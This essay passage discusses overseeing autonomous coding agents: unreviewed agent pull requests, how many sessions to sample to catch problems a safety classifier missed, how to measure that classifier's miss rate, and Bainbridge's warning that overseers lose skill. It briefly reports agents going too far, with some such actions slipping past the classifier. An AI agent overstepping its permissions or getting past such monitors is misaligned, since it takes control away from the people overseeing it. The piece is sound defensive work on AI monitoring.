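An engineer at Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m., and by 5 a.m. it had produced three pull requests. Anthropic reports that company users who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, though busier developers may have been more likely to adopt it. Someone has to review the extra code whether or not auto mode caused the increase.

Projects often seem to merge agents' code without human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent pull requests merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026 and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer on GitHub. Each project belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks, so these weren't all throwaway projects. Some developers may have read the code before opening the pull request, which GitHub wouldn't record.

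But the figure is a problem for a system that lets edits through because it assumes a person can review them later. If no one does, only the tests can keep the faulty billing function from affecting members' bills, and the function passed them. The reviewer needs the diff, the expected and actual results of a case with a refund, and the list of what the classifier blocked.

### Auditing a sample

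People can find false alarms by reading the list of blocked actions, but they can't find misses that way, because a dangerous action that the classifier allowed looks like any other allowed action. To find misses, somebody has to read randomly chosen sessions, including those that raised no alarm.

Suppose a problem is present in a share p of sessions, and reviewers recognise it in a share r of the cases they read. The chance that they find it at least once in n random sessions is

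1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, n has to be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − pr), rounded up.

| Sessions with the problem | Sessions to read if reviewers always recognise it | Sessions to read if they recognise 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,488 |

At ten minutes each, 299 sessions take about 50 hours and 748 take about 125. A 40% recognition rate isn't especially pessimistic, since people in the first round of Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed only 28% of the silent faults.

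A clean audit can therefore be less reassuring than it looks, because reviewers may miss cases. If they read 299 sessions and find nothing, they can be fairly confident that the problem affects fewer than 1% of sessions, provided they would always recognise it. If they recognise only 40% of cases, the limit rises to about 2.5%. A team can estimate its own recognition rate by planting known faults in the sample.

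The team can also save time by reading riskier sessions first. Suppose the problem affects 1% of sessions overall, and half of the affected sessions are among the 10% that touch production systems. The rate in that group is then 5%. Reviewers who always recognise the problem need to read only 59 of those sessions to have a 95% chance of finding it. They would need to read 538 of the other sessions to have the same chance. The team should still read some of the other sessions at random, in case it is wrong about where the risk is.

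Auditors need much the same records as someone investigating a complaint, from the user's request to the result of each command. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes logs that also include the network requests the software allowed or refused. When unusual activity triggers a security alert, another AI system examines these logs and passes its analysis to the security team. That should make alerts faster to handle, but it doesn't replace random sampling, because some problems may never trigger an alert.

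### Judging the classifier itself

Codex's reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it examines, but that figure is as hard to interpret as human users' approval rate.

A better test uses cases where the right answer is known. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far, but invented cases may be easier to recognise than real ones. Anthropic's 17% miss rate came from real cases, but there were only 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 17% figure may also be too low, because Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed couldn't be in the test, though random audits could find some of them to add.

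Another check is to run the same case through the classifier repeatedly, which works even when nobody knows the right answer. Gomes and McPeak describe doing this with Cursor's classifier. If it allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, its instructions were usually too vague. They also had to relabel their test cases whenever they changed the categories of behaviour the classifier should recognise. A company that relies on someone else's classifier needs to know when the supplier changes the model or the rules, because earlier audits may not apply to the new version.

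### Bainbridge's objection

All these tasks require people who can tell when the software is wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. The operator watches the automation and may have to take over when it fails. Taking over requires the skill to control the process by hand and the understanding to diagnose the fault, but physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, whereas an inexperienced operator makes it swing back and forth around the target.

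A developer who stops reading commands gets less practice at judging them, but still has to answer the few questions the software couldn't settle. After months without an obvious mistake, she may also grow complacent about the classifier and stop opening the list of blocked actions. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who start out with agents may never develop the skills they need to oversee them.

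*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites evidence of skill loss in other fields. One study found that flight deck automation erodes airline pilots' fine-motor flying skills, and another addresses the risk that endoscopists lose skill after using AI in colonoscopies. Reading a shell command is a different kind of skill, so neither study shows how quickly developers would lose it.

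*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) raises a broader doubt, citing Ben Green's survey of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people largely can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can create a false sense of security.

One reply to Bainbridge is that permission prompts never gave most people much practice. Someone who approves commands without reading them isn't learning to judge them, and loses little when the prompts stop. This probably describes most of Anthropic's testers, but the careful minority do lose useful practice, and they may be the best candidates for auditing the software.

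A blocked agent can also wait, whereas an operator may have to stabilise a running plant immediately. The developer can spend an hour reading the documentation, and an auditor can take longer. This makes a lack of recent practice less dangerous, but the developer still has to understand the command eventually. Bainbridge notes that some operators are expected to call a more experienced colleague when the automation goes wrong. A software team could do the same, as long as some members are still gaining that experience.

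Auditing the classifier could give people some of this practice. A reviewer who judges each session before seeing the classifier's verdict exercises the skill she needs, and any disagreement between them is worth investigating. A few specialists with hours set aside for this might keep their skills better than a hundred developers who each answer an occasional prompt. A second classifier could audit the first more cheaply, but if the two use similar models they may miss the same things, and somebody would then have to judge both.

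Codex's and Cursor's automated reviewers date only from the spring of 2026, so nobody yet knows whether people who rely on them for years will still be able to judge them. To find out, a company could test its own staff every few months on sessions where the right answer is known.
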